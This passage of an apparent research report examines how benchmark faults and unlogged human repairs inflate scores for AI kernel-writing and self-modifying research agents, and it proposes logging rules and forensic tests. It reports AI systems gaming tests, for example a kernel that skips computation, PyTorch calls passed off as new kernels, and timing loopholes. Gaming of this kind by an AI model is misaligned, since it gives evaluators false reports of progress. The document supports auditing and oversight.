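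The correction also changed how CUDA-L1 compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, a simpler method. CUDA-L1's main idea is to show the model earlier programs with their speeds and have it work out why some were faster. In the first version of the paper, CUDA-L1 and ordinary reinforcement learning each beat the original code on 242 tasks. In the later version, CUDA-L1 succeeded on 96% of tasks and ordinary reinforcement learning on 88.4%, a lead of 19 tasks. By this measure, the correction strengthened the case for CUDA-L1, even though it removed most of the headline speedup.

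Li and colleagues also tested four models that searched for faster code without further training. In the first version, the weakest of them beat the original code on 127 tasks, or 51%. The later version reports that all four did so on more than 70%. A stricter clock can't explain this increase, because waiting longer can only remove successes. Either the team ran these baselines again or the later sentence is loosely worded.

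The results also differ for the H100, where the later paper gives an average speedup of 2.39 and DeepReinforce gives 3.85. Their figures for the other cards agree to within about 0.01. The paper concludes that the programs work most consistently on the A100, but according to the web page they work best on the H100. Neither passage explains the difference.

An old figure can also stay online after it has been corrected. The *CUDA-L1* abstract on Hugging Face still gives 17.7, while the developers' comment below it gives 3.12. The abstract for the ICLR conference also gives 3.12.

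### Different repairs under one name

Researchers have dealt with KernelBench's faults in different ways, so KernelBench scores in two papers may not come from the same test.

Some of the tasks were themselves faulty. One asked for the mean of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to 1. That mean depends only on the number of outputs, so a program could return a constant without reading the input. Other tasks had correct answers so close to zero that a program could return zeros and stay within the harness's error tolerance. When METR re-evaluated KernelBench, it removed 43 tasks for faults like these. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab kept some of the tasks that METR had flagged, because real programs do similar things. It patched most of the rest and replaced only those it couldn't fix.

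The lab also changed the size of many tasks. Starting a kernel takes a little time however much work it does, and on small tasks this overhead can hide a real improvement. The lab enlarged one very short task, a simple function called ReLU, so that its running time rose from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97. If 0.010 milliseconds of the original time was overhead, halving the useful work would have given a speedup of only 1.13. With the same overhead, halving the useful work in the enlarged task would give a speedup of almost 2.

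Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a tolerance of 0.0001 in *CudaForge*, which would catch many of the programs that return zeros. In their system, one model writes kernels and another reads measurements from the GPU and suggests improvements. It reached an average speedup of 1.68 over the 250 tasks. They cite 1.10 for Kevin-32B, a model trained to write kernels, but that figure covers only Levels 1 and 2. These figures are not directly comparable with CUDA-L1's 3.12 because the tasks, cards and checks differ.

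Researchers also disagree about what the agent is supposed to produce. Zhang, Wang and colleagues object that CUDA-L1 often returns official PyTorch code when it should be optimising a CUDA kernel. For example, its one-line answer to the diagonal-matrix task is useful to anyone who needs the result quickly, but it contains no new kernel. The Stanford lab lists calling ready-made PyTorch operations among the ways to evade the benchmark's purpose.

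CUDA-L1's best corrected result, the speedup of 120, raises a similar problem. DeepReinforce says that the program checks whether a certain minimum value is zero and, if so, skips the entire computation. The code printed with this example caps every value at the minimum and then raises anything lower back up to it, so when the minimum is zero, every output is zero. (The text above the code describes a different sequence of operations, so one of the two may belong to another task.) The shortcut is clever, but the speedup reflects a badly designed task more than a fast kernel. CUDA-L1's average would be 2.65 without this result, and 2.40 without the diagonal-matrix result as well. Two debatable tasks out of 250 therefore account for nearly a quarter of the total speedup, even with correct timing.

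To rule out impossible claims, the Stanford lab recommends comparing a kernel's time with the fastest time the hardware allows. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in a common low-precision format takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second. A kernel that seems to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds must be skipping work or being timed incorrectly. This check needs only the card's specifications, but it can't catch a false speedup that stays within the limit.

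### Which faults developers find themselves

In both projects, the errors that outsiders found had made the scores too high. Such errors would be likely to survive if developers mostly looked for bugs when a score disappointed them, but these developers had also found some of the false successes themselves. Halfacree reports that Sakana AI threw out some early results after discovering that the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run, a fault close to the one readers later exposed. Li and colleagues found and disclosed two of their model's tricks before anyone outside complained.

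Outside readers may have found what the developers missed because they used a different harness, not because they were more suspicious. A developer can spot a program that shrinks the problem by reading its code. The stream loophole is harder to see because the program may calculate the right answer while the clock stops at the wrong time. A reader who writes a separate timing script is less likely to repeat that error. CUDA-L1 repeated its measurements many times, but apparently always with the same clock.

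Outside corrections can also raise scores. The Stanford lab credits a researcher, Tri Dao, with noticing that many KernelBench tasks were too short. That fault could make a good kernel look no better than a mediocre one, so fixing it could raise some speedups.

Two projects can't show which kinds of fault developers usually miss, especially when both used the same benchmark. Readers are also more likely to test a claimed 100-fold speedup than a 1.1-fold one, and nobody has much reason to investigate a kernel that is faster than its developers said. Faults that developers fix before publication may never appear in a paper. To compare the two groups fairly, a reader would need a list of every scoring fault each project found, including those fixed before publication, and the effect of each repair on the score.

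## How much projects disclose, and what a sufficient record contains

Nobody seems to have counted how many projects publish a list of the faults they repaired during a run. The closest count, by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous Research Agents*, covers what developers release in general. They searched papers on 24 research systems for the files and facts that a reviewer would need to check the results. Most developers had released their code, but only a third had released a log of what the system did.

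### What 24 research systems released

Ding and colleagues searched several databases for work published between 2023 and June 2026, then added a few older or neighbouring systems by hand for contrast. They screened 125 records, kept 35 and coded 26 from the full text. Two of those were a study and a position paper, which left 24 systems that someone could in principle run. (They didn't test whether the released code works.)

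| What the developers released or stated | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 of 24 | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 of 24 | 38% |
| At least one point where a person takes part | 21 of 24 | 88% |

An execution trace is a run log. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. Sharing the seed helps others reproduce a run but doesn't show whether anyone edited the run. One of the nine systems, ResearchAgent, released seeds without traces, so eight of 24 systems, or 33%, released traces that could help readers find human edits.

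For the 88% figure, Ding and colleagues recorded whether a person supplies a topic, a template or a baseline, or approves individual steps. In their full table, 12 systems take human input only in the set-up, nine also involve a person at individual steps, and three run without human involvement once started. None of these categories covers unplanned repairs. For example, the entry for The AI Scientist lists its topic, template and baseline but omits that a person had to intervene when its processes multiplied, which the system's own paper mentions.

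The 88% is the share of systems that have a human entry point, not a disclosure rate. The three systems that bring it below 100% have no human entry point, so a project that truthfully reported no human involvement would lower the figure. Yet the survey's checklist uses it as the share of projects that state their entry points, a disclosure meant to guard against hidden labour.

One person coded all 24 systems for Ding and colleagues, and a second person re-coded ten of them on four points. The two agreed on 90% of the ten systems for released files, 60% for how developers selected results, 60% for novelty checks and 50% for level of autonomy. Nobody re-coded the human entry points. The second coder read only abstracts, which Ding and colleagues say rarely mention released code, so the 90% is hard to interpret. They advise readers to trust the direction of the less certain rates more than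 the exact values. Changing the code for one system moves a rate by about four percentage points.

### Why released code doesn't settle the matter

A public repository normally shows the code as it was at publication or as it is today, but the paper's scores may come from several earlier versions. If someone repairs the parser after iteration 30 of an 80-iteration run, the repository will contain the repaired parser, and a reader will probably assume that it produced all 80 scores. A dated history of changes helps only if the developers also recorded which revision produced each score.

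Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, tested how often a reader can recover that link. They used the records that four research systems, including their own, had kept on three machine-learning tasks to check whether the code that ran matched the method each system said it had tested. Within a fixed budget, the auditors couldn't verify 86 of 114 such claims from the other three systems combined, and they confirmed only two mismatches. For the team's own system, they couldn't verify seven of 122 and confirmed one mismatch.

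AI Scientist-v2 accounts for 29 of the 86 unverifiable claims, even though Ding and colleagues list it among the systems that release code, prompts and traces. Releasing all three may therefore still leave readers unable to match a result to the code that produced it. In one run that Wang and colleagues examined, AI Scientist-v2 proposed an add-on to an existing model but implemented a replacement for it.

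The comparison favours a system built to keep these records, and its builders did the judging. But their distinction between a missing record and a confirmed mismatch is also useful for human edits. If a project published no log, a reader can't tell whether anyone made edits during its run.

### Judging autonomy by what people did

Ross King led the team that built Adam, a laboratory robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), King argues that a system's autonomy should be rated on the human interventions observed rather than its developers' publicity, and that a system should not get high credit "when experts invisibly repair its reasoning". The record he proposes would show who chose the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, resolved failures, chose the analysis and interpreted the result.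 It would also weigh each intervention, since replacing a bottle of reagent is not comparable to supplying the decisive idea.

Raters can't see repairs that a team doesn't disclose. If they lowered the score for each intervention they found, a team that logged 30 repairs would score worse than a team that made 30 and logged none. King largely avoids this by naming a complete log of interventions as the strong evidence for autonomy, so a team without one can't support a high rating, however few interventions anyone can find.

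His argument is about repairs to an agent's reasoning and applies less well to repairs to the test. A developer who fixes a rounding error in the grader has done none of the agent's thinking, so the fix shouldn't lower the agent's autonomy rating. The log should still include it because it can change the score.

Simpler measures can miss repairs altogether. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on systems for chemistry, defines a human-intervention rate as

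R = mandatory human checkpoints / consequential decisions.

A system that required five approvals in 100 decisions has a rate of 0.05, whether people repaired it thirty times or never. In the alloy project of Fei and colleagues, the nine approvals would probably count and the four technical fixes would not. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a fuller account that covers human work before, during and after a run, because the number of unattended hours alone can hide how much work the result took. This account would include preparation such as Fujimura's 13 development runs. Systems are harder to rank by a description than by a single number, but readers need the description to know what people contributed.

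### A record for one parser fix

A reader can judge most mid-run patches from seven pieces of information. The table lists them for an invented run in which an agent attempts 50 tasks at each iteration and the best-scoring version always writes the next one.

| Field | Entry for the invented fix |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 June, 16:20, after the test of version 7 and before iteration 8 |
| Author | A developer; the agent had not proposed the change |
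| Exact code difference | In the parser, `^(\d+)$` became `^(\d+) ?[a-z]*$` |
| Reason | The parser rejected six correct answers from version 7 because a unit followed the number |
| Score that prompted the edit | Version 7 scored 28%, six points below version 5. The developer then read its 36 failed tasks and none of its passes |
| Harness version on every score | 1.3 for all scores so far and 1.4 from now on. Version 7 has 28% under 1.3 and 40% under 1.4 |
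| Treatment of earlier results | Applied parser 1.4 to the saved answers of all eight versions and kept the old scores. Version 4 rose from 30% to 44%, version 6 from 32% to 36%, and version 5 stayed at 34%. Versions 6 and 7 had been built on version 5. Nobody repeated those iterations |

The exact code change can show a reader problems that the stated reason doesn't. The old line accepted only a whole number, while the new one also accepts a number followed by letters and discards the letters. If the correct answer is 12 metres, an agent that writes "12 cm" now passes. The developer has stopped the parser from rejecting some correct answers but may have made it accept wrong ones. A reader couldn't learn this from a summary such as "parser now accepts units", even though that summary is accurate.

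The entry on the prompting score tells readers that a disappointing result started the search for errors and that nobody checked the passes.

The last entry shows that the fault had already affected the run. Version 4 was the best agent in the archive, but the search twice built on version 5 instead because the parser had lost seven of version 4's correct answers. Without this entry, a reader could see the jump in version 7's score but couldn't tell that two iterations had started from the wrong parent.

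"Harness version" has to cover more than the scoring code. Luo (2026), in *XScientist*, lists what researchers should hold fixed before comparing two systems, and the same list applies to two iterations of one system. It includes the revision of the tasks, the model and its settings, the time limit, the number of retries, network access, the version of the evaluator and the treatment of failed runs. The treatment of failed runs alone can more than double a score. In one of Luo's small tests, a system solved two of ten tasks and submitted nothing on six others, where the model provider had failed. Luo reports 2 out of 10, or 20%, but leaving out the six failures would raise the score to 2 out of 4, or 50%.

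Writing such an entry might take ten minutes. Deciding which events need one is the larger burden, since a long run may include hundreds of restarts. A reasonable compromise is for software to log the time and job of each routine restart, and for people to write full entries for any change to code, limits, tasks or instructions.

### The rule for clinical trials

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a reporting guideline for randomised trials in medicine. It asks authors to report important changes made to a trial after it began, including changes to the outcomes measured, and to give the reasons.

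The guideline allows changes. A trial that recruits too slowly may have to admit older patients, just as a run may have to continue with a longer time limit. The reason matters because replacing the main outcome after seeing that the treatment had no effect on it is much more suspect than replacing it because a measuring device broke. In an agent run, the score that prompted an edit helps readers make the same kind of judgment.

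Agent projects would need a stricter rule than CONSORT's, which covers only "important" changes and so relies on authors to recognise them. In a self-modifying run, a developer often can't tell which changes are important when making them. It would be safer to log every change and discuss in the paper those that turned out to matter.

Clinical trials also tend to leave a record outside the research team. Investigators commonly register their plans in a public database before they enrol anyone, and an ethics committee reviews amendments. A reader can compare the final paper with those documents. Most agent projects have no such outside record, though Fujimura's registered plan came close.

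### Four rules for repairs during a run

Reporting a patch doesn't by itself make the scores comparable. A team can make them comparable by following one of four rules, and the published costs of SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) give an idea of what each rule would cost.

| Rule | Extra cost | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the harness until the run ends | None | Every score affected by a known fault, and every parent chosen with it |
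| Change it only between fixed periods | About $350 for each DGM agent tested on both harnesses | Scores from different periods, except for the agents tested twice |
| Re-score the archive after each repair | Almost nothing for a parser fix with saved answers; about $7,000 at DGM's iteration 40 if agents must repeat the tasks | Agents already descended from a wrong parent |
| Do a clean rerun | About $7,000 for SICA; about $22,000 and two weeks for DGM | Differences due to chance, and any fault nobody has found yet |

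With fixed periods, a team might divide an 80-iteration run into four blocks of 20 and save all its repairs for the three breaks, so that scores within a block are comparable. To compare scores between blocks, the team tests some agents on both the old and the new harness. It needs to test several because a repair can help one agent much more than another. Testing five agents would cost about $1,750 per break at DGM's prices.

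Re-scoring gets more expensive as the archive grows. With about half of its agents surviving, DGM's archive would hold roughly 10 agents at iteration 20, 20 at 40 and 31 at 60. If a team raised the time limit at each of those points and retested every agent at $350 each, it would spend about $21,000, nearly the price of a new run. Making all three changes together at iteration 60 would cost about $11,000. The estimate is rough because DGM tested some agents on more tasks than others, but it suggests that teams should re-score immediately after cheap repairs and group the expensive ones.

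Of the four, only a clean rerun, such as the one OpenAI did for OpenAI Five, removes the effect of wrong parents, but repeating the whole run may not be necessary. In the invented example, the search first chose a wrong parent at iteration 6, so the team could keep the first five iterations and repeat only the rest. This works if the search always picks the top version and the agent's reading of the old scores didn't influence its earlier edits. Under DGM's weighted draw, a faulty score can affect the choice of parent as soon as it enters the archive.

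Reruns also give a team more chances to get a good result. Zhou and colleagues warn that studies of self-modifying agents need controls that separate improvement from the effect of extra attempts. A team that does three clean reruns should report all three scores, not just the best.

### Whether freezing a known fault wastes the run

The main objection to freezing is that it makes a team spend money on results it already knows are wrong. If a team finds a bad parser at iteration 20 of a DGM-style run, it has already spent about $5,500 and three and a half days. Continuing without a fix would cost another $16,500 for a search that chooses parents by faulty scores.

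The objection is right about that case, but the better response is to stop and restart with the repaired parser. The team loses a quarter of its budget but gets a run with no mid-run patch. At iteration 60, the same restart would discard $16,500 of work to protect the remaining $5,500. It makes more sense at that point to repair the parser, re-score the archive, finish the run and report the patch. The claim about the final agent should then be weaker, because people corrected the search partway through.

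The size of the fault matters as well as its timing. A parser that loses one answer in 50 may not change any choice of parent, and re-scoring the saved answers would show whether it did. Under SICA's rule, if no parent would have changed, the team can correct the published scores without repeating the run.

A team that wants to compare this run with an earlier one under the same harness can also let the old parser choose the parents until the end, run the repaired parser on the same answers, and publish both sets of scores. The faulty scores still guide the search, so this is a poor way to get the best agent.

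Any rule should let people deal with emergencies. If an agent's processes are filling a shared machine, someone has to kill them, and logging it afterwards is enough. For long and expensive runs, the most practical policy is probably to make ordinary repairs only at fixed breaks, re-score the archive during those breaks, and do a clean rerun when the main claim is that the agent improved without help.

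### Records that keep old entries

People forget to write log entries, and a tidy final document tends to replace the messy history behind it. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, Argonne National Laboratory, 2026) proposes a standard record that software would produce during a run. In this record, each version of a program, dataset, measurement or claim is called an artifact and has a permanent identifier. Each score is linked to one artifact and to the version of the evaluator that produced it. If a later evaluator gives a different result, the record keeps both.

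In a self-modifying run, the record also treats the agent's code and the evaluator's definition as artifacts. A reader could then check which version of the agent earned each score, and whether anyone had changed the evaluator shortly before an agent was accepted. Each human instruction gets its own entry, which names the person who gave it and the part of the run it affected. A team that has to keep something private can withhold the contents of an entry, but the record still shows that the event happened.

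This format would hold most of the seven fields in the parser example. The minimum entry for a human instruction doesn't require a reason or the score that prompted it, though a team could link to both. Yin and colleagues propose a design and ways to test it but report no trial with real reviewers. They also don't specify how small a change deserves its own entry, a problem that also makes handwritten logs incomplete.

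XScientist is a working system along similar lines. Luo modelled it on Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. It stores hypotheses, experiments, results and claims as linked entries, and its normal commands cannot overwrite them. A correction becomes a new entry that points to the one it replaces. Failed and abandoned attempts stay in the history if someone recorded them.

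Luo tested the checks on 20 small machine-learning experiments. He made six damaged copies of each, for example by changing a score or deleting the code, and XScientist rejected all 120 copies and none of the originals. Ordinary Git did equally well, but it reported only which files had changed, while XScientist reported what was wrong and where. Re-running the code isn't a sufficient check. In one of the six changes, Luo added a line that printed some text. The score stayed the same, so the copy passed a rerun, and only a comparison of the file's contents revealed the edit.

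Luo chose the faults himself and used one simple dataset, so the test doesn't show how XScientist would perform over weeks of real work. XScientist also protects only what is done through its own commands. Luo acknowledges that it can't recover events nobody recorded, that someone with direct access to the storage can bypass its rules, and that an operator who controls everything could invent a consistent false history.

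Most gaps would have a more ordinary cause. Suppose a developer manually doubles the memory limit on the computing cluster because jobs keep crashing. The limit was never in the recorded files, so every file still matches its stored fingerprint. The next agents crash less often, but the record doesn't show why.

Software could reveal some undisclosed changes by recording the conditions at the start of each test instead of relying on what people enter. With every score, it could save the memory and time limits, the installed packages and a hash of the scoring code. A doubled memory limit would then appear as an unexplained difference between two tests, but a manual restart might still leave only a gap between two timestamps.

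## Detecting unreported edits from published logs

Few projects save the memory limits, package versions and scoring code used to produce each score, so a reader who suspects a mid-run patch usually has to look for its side effects. For instance, a line of code may have no recorded author, or an error may disappear from every version on the same afternoon. The five tests below check for such signs. Most need a run log, which only eight of the 24 systems in Ding and colleagues' survey released. The tests can show that something changed and roughly when, but not why nobody reported it, and nearly every sign can have an innocent cause.

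| Test | What it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover code | The seed agent, every recorded change and a separately released final version | Edits to the agent's code that lasted to the end and have no recorded author |
| Separate branches | Each version's parent and a saved copy of its code | An edit to code that all versions share |
| Vanishing errors | Error messages from every version, with times | A repair to the parser, the sandbox or the scoring code |
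| Restarts and history | Timestamps, harness versions and the code repository's history | When someone may have stepped in |
| Paired rerun | One old version, the tasks, and the harness before and after the edit | How much the edit changed the score |

### An invented log of eight versions

Suppose a project tests each version of a self-modifying agent on the same 50 tasks. It publishes the log below, a saved copy of every version, and a list of the changes each agent made to itself. The paper reports that the agent improved from 28% to 54% and mentions no human edits.

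| Version | Parent | Test began | Score | "Answer unreadable" errors | "File not found" errors | Time limit per command | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Mon 09:00 | 28% | 8 | 5 | 60 s | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0 | Mon 13:00 | 32% | 7 | 6 | 60 s | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0 | Mon 17:00 | 30% | 9 | 4 | 60 s | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1 | Mon 21:00 | 36% | 8 | 0 | 60 s | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2 | Tue 01:00 | 34% | 7 | 5 | 60 s | 2.1 |
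| 5 | 3 | Tue 11:00 | 52% | 0 | 0 | 120 s | blank |
| 6 | 4 | Tue 15:00 | 48% | 0 | 5 | 120 s | blank |
| 7 | 5 | Tue 19:00 | 54% | 0 | 0 | 120 s | blank |

Versions 1, 3, 5 and 7 form one branch, and versions 2, 4 and 6 form another. The two branches share only the seed agent, version 0.

### Leftover code

The reader can use Git to apply the recorded changes of the final version and its ancestors (here, versions 1, 3, 5 and 7) to the seed agent in order, and then to compare the result with the released final version. The reader leaves out the changes on the other branch because they never entered the final version.

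In the invented run, one difference is unexplained. The seed agent allows each command 60 seconds and the released settings file allows 120, but none of the four recorded changes edits that line.

A recorded change normally includes a few of the lines around it. If it won't apply because those lines don't match the file, something altered the file earlier without leaving a log entry. The mismatch helps date the missing edit, which comparing the first and last versions can't do.

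Most leftover differences come from routine changes. Before releasing code, developers often delete passwords, rename folders and add comments, and a formatting program may rewrite every file. Running the same formatter on both copies removes many of these differences. The test misses any edit that a later version undid and any edit outside the agent's folder, where most scoring code sits. If the developers released a seed agent that already contains the fix, the comparison will not show it, although the seed's published score may then be impossible to reproduce.

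### The same change on separate branches

When an agent edits a version, only that version's descendants inherit the edit. A reader can therefore mark every version that contains a given change and look for entry points, which are versions that have the change when their parents don't. An edit by one agent should have a single entry point.

The 120-second limit was introduced in two versions, 5 and 6, whose parents both have a 60-second limit, as does the seed agent, their only common ancestor. The simplest explanation is that the project copies a shared settings file into each new version and someone edited that file on Tuesday morning.

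Two agents could also have had the same idea. In Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), each parent analyses its own test logs and proposes the next feature, so two branches limited by the same short timeout may both increase it. One changed number is therefore weak evidence, while an identical twenty-line function with identical comments would be much stronger. In the invented run, the recorded changes for versions 5 and 6 both omit the new limit, so a coincidence would require two agents to have made the same edit and both failed to record it.

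Some systems can edit shared code themselves. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a research agent at Meta that runs experiments on the company's recommendation models. Its background monitors kept failing after three to five hours because their conversation history filled up. The agent designed a replacement that starts afresh at each check and submitted it as a change to the program that manages all the experiments. A reader who saw only the effects might have attributed the repair to an engineer.

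Iteration numbers can also be an unreliable guide to which versions came after an edit. DGM ran two iterations at once on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot, so iteration 32 may have started before iteration 31 finished. The start time of each test is a better guide.

### An error that disappears everywhere

Counting error messages can reveal repairs to code that the project never released. In the invented log, "File not found" disappears at version 3 and is also absent from its descendants, versions 5 and 7, but still appears in versions 4 and 6 on the other branch, as expected if an agent made the repair itself. "Answer unreadable" disappears from both branches between versions 4 and 5, which suggests a change to something they share, most likely the parser.

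Luck is an unlikely explanation for a common error. If about 8 tasks in 50 normally trigger it, the chance that none does in one test is 0.84⁵⁰, or about one in 6,000. A rare error is less informative. One that turns up on average once per 50 tasks will be absent from a single test 36% of the time, and from three tests in a row about one time in 20. (Both figures treat the tasks as independent, which is only roughly true.)

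A system that learns can also make an error disappear everywhere. Auto-RecSys keeps a "playbook" for each recommendation model, which every new session reads before it starts work. When a job fails, the system records the cause and the fix there. After it recorded that one type of graphics processor caused repeated failures, later sessions chose another type. Readers can distinguish this from a human repair by looking for a playbook entry that describes the error and is dated before the error disappeared.

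Li and colleagues measured the effect over 31 iterations on one model. They counted "major fix steps", log entries in which the agent was recovering from an operational failure such as a rejected job or the wrong hardware setting. They excluded ordinary debugging of new ideas because it depends more on the idea than on the playbook. As the playbook grew, the count fell from 4.0 to 1.3 per iteration.

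The recommendation model changed at iteration 21. The new baseline combined a different way of compiling the code, a new component and several adapters, and it needed different hardware and package versions. The next five iterations all required operational repairs, including for two kinds of failure that hadn't appeared before. The last six iterations averaged 0.5 fix steps, or three in total, all in the same iteration.

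Li and colleagues report the change openly, but it still shows what a large outside change can look like in a log. Errors that suddenly appear can be a sign of such a change, as can errors that vanish. Without the paper's explanation, a reader could use the log measures to date the disruption to iteration 21 but not to identify who or what caused it.

### Restarts, missing version numbers and commit histories

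In the invented log, the tests begin four hours apart except between versions 4 and 5, where the gap is ten hours. The harness version is blank from then on. The project's public repository contains a parser repair from a developer's account, dated Tuesday at 10:20, that makes the parser accept a number followed by a unit. The paper doesn't mention this repair. It doesn't affect the time limit, which remains unexplained.

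A gap in a published log is weak evidence of an unreported edit, because many systems restart without help. The release notes for aiming-lab's *AutoResearchClaw v0.3.2*, a system that turns research ideas into papers, list automatic detection of interrupted runs that can be resumed. In one Auto-RecSys experiment, an agent finished a code change and then crashed when its server's lease expired. A second agent on another server found that the earlier commit (a saved change in the repository) was missing from its copy of the code. It read the first agent's log, fetched the draft from Meta's code-review system and carried on. An outside reader might have taken the new machine and the missing commit as signs that a person had intervened.

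The author names on commits are also unreliable. An agent often commits its changes under the account of whoever started it, and a developer may ask an agent to write a fix and then commit it personally. A commit from a developer's account is a reason to read the change, but it doesn't prove that the developer wrote it.

Git stores two dates with each commit, one for when the author wrote it and one for when it entered the current history. If forty commits written over six weeks all entered the history on release day, someone rebuilt the history. Teams often do this to remove a password or a huge file, and many release their code as a single commit with no earlier history. Anyone can set either date by hand.

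### One old version under two harnesses

The paired rerun measures what a harness edit was worth. The reader takes one version from before the suspected edit and runs it under both harnesses, then compares the results task by task. In the invented case, the repository still contains harness 2.1 and the repaired parser, which can be called 2.2. Version 3 gives these results:

| | Passes under 2.2 | Fails under 2.2 |
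|---|---|---|
| Passes under 2.1 | 17 | 1 |
| Fails under 2.1 | 9 | 23 |

Version 3 scores 18 out of 50 (36%) under the old harness and 26 out of 50 (52%) under the new one. The 40 tasks with the same result both times don't help to tell the harnesses apart. If the harness made no difference, each of the other ten would be equally likely to change in either direction. The chance of a split of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0, in either direction, is

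2 × (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 22 / 1,024 ≈ 0.021,

or about one in 47. Treating the two scores as separate samples would hide much of this evidence, because sampling error then includes the luck of which tasks each version got. The same 16-point gap would arise by chance about one time in ten.

If the project saved the agent's raw answers, the reader can run the same answers through both parsers. Only the parser differs, so it caused every changed result and no statistical test is needed. Outsiders exposed a fault in KernelBench in a similar way, by swapping the order in which the harness ran two programs. A new run of the agent does need the paired test, and the reader should alternate between the harnesses so that a slow hour at the model provider affects both.

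Under the new parser, version 3 gets the same score that version 5 got in the published log. The parser repair could therefore account for the entire 16-point rise from parent to child, and version 5's own edit and the longer time limit may have added nothing. The repair could also account for part of the agent's gain over the whole run. If all eight of the seed agent's unreadable answers were correct, it would score 44% under the new parser instead of 28%, and the gain to 54% would be ten points instead of 26, before allowing for luck and the time limit.

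The rerun shows only that two harnesses score differently. The clean break in the "Answer unreadable" errors suggests that the project switched between them during the run. An old harness may also fail on a reader's machine because a library has since changed, so it is worth checking first that the old version still gets roughly its published score.

### What DGM's files allow

DGM is a good case for these tests. Its developers released the seed agent's code, the seed's logs and scores on SWE-bench and Polyglot, and the code that runs both benchmarks. A separate online folder is meant to hold all the model output from the paper's experiments.

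The leftover-code test seems hard to apply to this release. The main code folder contains the initial agent, the outer loop, the prompts and the tools, but no separate copy of the best final agent. A reader could try to rebuild that agent from the model output, but would have nothing independent to compare it with. The code release is therefore not evidence for or against a mid-run patch.

The seed agent's logs may be more useful. If they include the bug fixes the agent submitted for each task, a reader could rescore those fixes with the released SWE-bench code and compare the results with the published ones, without paying to run a model. A difference would suggest that the test environment had changed since the seed's test, though a newer version of a library could also cause one.

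The paper also names the models, which helps explain changes in scores. In the SWE-bench runs, the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents and attempted the tasks. In the Polyglot runs, Claude edited the agents, but OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks. If Polyglot scores had shifted on all branches at once, a change to o3-mini would be one of the first explanations to check. Such a change would not affect the edits, since Claude made them.

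### Which AutoResearchClaw the paper tested

When a paper doesn't name the version it tested, the project's release notes can narrow it down. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system scored 54.7% higher than AI Scientist-v2 on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning topics. The paper doesn't identify a release or commit, but it mentions several features that can be dated from the release notes.

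aiming-lab's *AutoResearchClaw v0.4.0* lists SmartPause, which stops to ask a person when the system is unsure, and aiming-lab's *AutoResearchClaw v0.5.0* lists new tasks and new topic labels.

| What the paper mentions | What the release notes suggest |
|---|---|
| A registry of verified results | 0.3.2 or later |
| SmartPause | 0.4.0 or later |
| Topics labelled T01 to T25 | Before 0.5.0, which renamed them |
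| Topics labelled ML01 to ML25 | 0.5.0 or later |
| Numbered tasks in physics, biology and statistics | 0.5.0 or later |

No single release matches every row. The experiments on human intervention use the old labels, while the science tasks use the new ones. The team may have run the intervention experiments with code from around 0.4.0 and added the science tasks later. They may equally have used one unreleased version throughout and left some old labels in the text, since code can exist before it appears in release notes.

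The topic labels may refer to different topics in the intervention study and the benchmark. According to an appendix, topics T01 to T10 in the intervention study include reinforcement learning and finance, but the benchmark's list of those ten topics contains neither.

The average score on the science tasks is another clue. Liu and colleagues give AutoResearchClaw an overall 0.867 and describe this as an average over 20 tasks, seven in biology, three in statistics and ten in physics. Their averages for the three fields are 0.912, 0.898 and 0.489, which would make the overall score at most 0.70. However, seven biology runs, two statistics runs and one physics run give

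(7 × 0.912 + 2 × 0.898 + 0.489) / 10 = 0.867.

The same mix of ten runs also reproduces the overall scores of the two competing systems, 0.090 and 0.084. (According to the paper, the third statistics run failed a check and was left out of that field's average.) The overall scores therefore probably come from a stage when only one physics task had a result, and the physics average of 0.489 may still be that one result. The table and its description seem to date from different stages of the project, but this doesn't suggest that anyone patched the system.

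The paper is also inconsistent about how often people intervened. Its results table lists six interventions for the mode that produced the best papers and 23 for the mode that stops at every stage. The text gives 19 and 29. The larger numbers may include extra pauses that the system triggered. All the interventions were scripted in advance, so the team should be able to confirm the correct count.

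Among the earlier releases, aiming-lab's *AutoResearchClaw v0.2.0* lists a fix for a "metric direction mismatch", which sounds like confusion over whether higher or lower scores are better. *AutoResearchClaw v0.3.1* describes a new way to extract data from the model's replies. The notes for version 0.3.2 list more than 100 bug fixes, most with no description of what changed. The paper uses features from 0.3.2 and later, so these fixes probably came before its experiments. A reader who compared the published scores with results from an older release would still be comparing different programs.

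### Tracing a change back to its reason

Another way to identify an edit's author is to look for what prompted the edit. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, using the saved files of their own research system, Sibyl. They looked for three linked items: a signal that something was wrong, a trail of files, and a later change in what the system did.

They found eight cases they considered secure. The change typically came one iteration after the signal and never more than three iterations later. In a project on a training technique called weight decay, the reviews at iteration 13 found an unstable controller, corrupted control experiments and negative results hidden in the draft. At iteration 14 the system repaired the controller, passed all nine stability tests, checked its numbers against the raw logs and narrowed its claim.

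Changes with a trail like this are probably the system's own work. To find human edits, a reader would have to list every change and look for ones that no earlier message, error or review explains. Sibyl's audit can't show how often that would work, because Wang and colleagues picked out successful links by hand, in a system they had built, and didn't count the changes without a recorded reason. The three-iteration maximum comes from eight cases, so it is a sensible distance to search first but not a cut-off.

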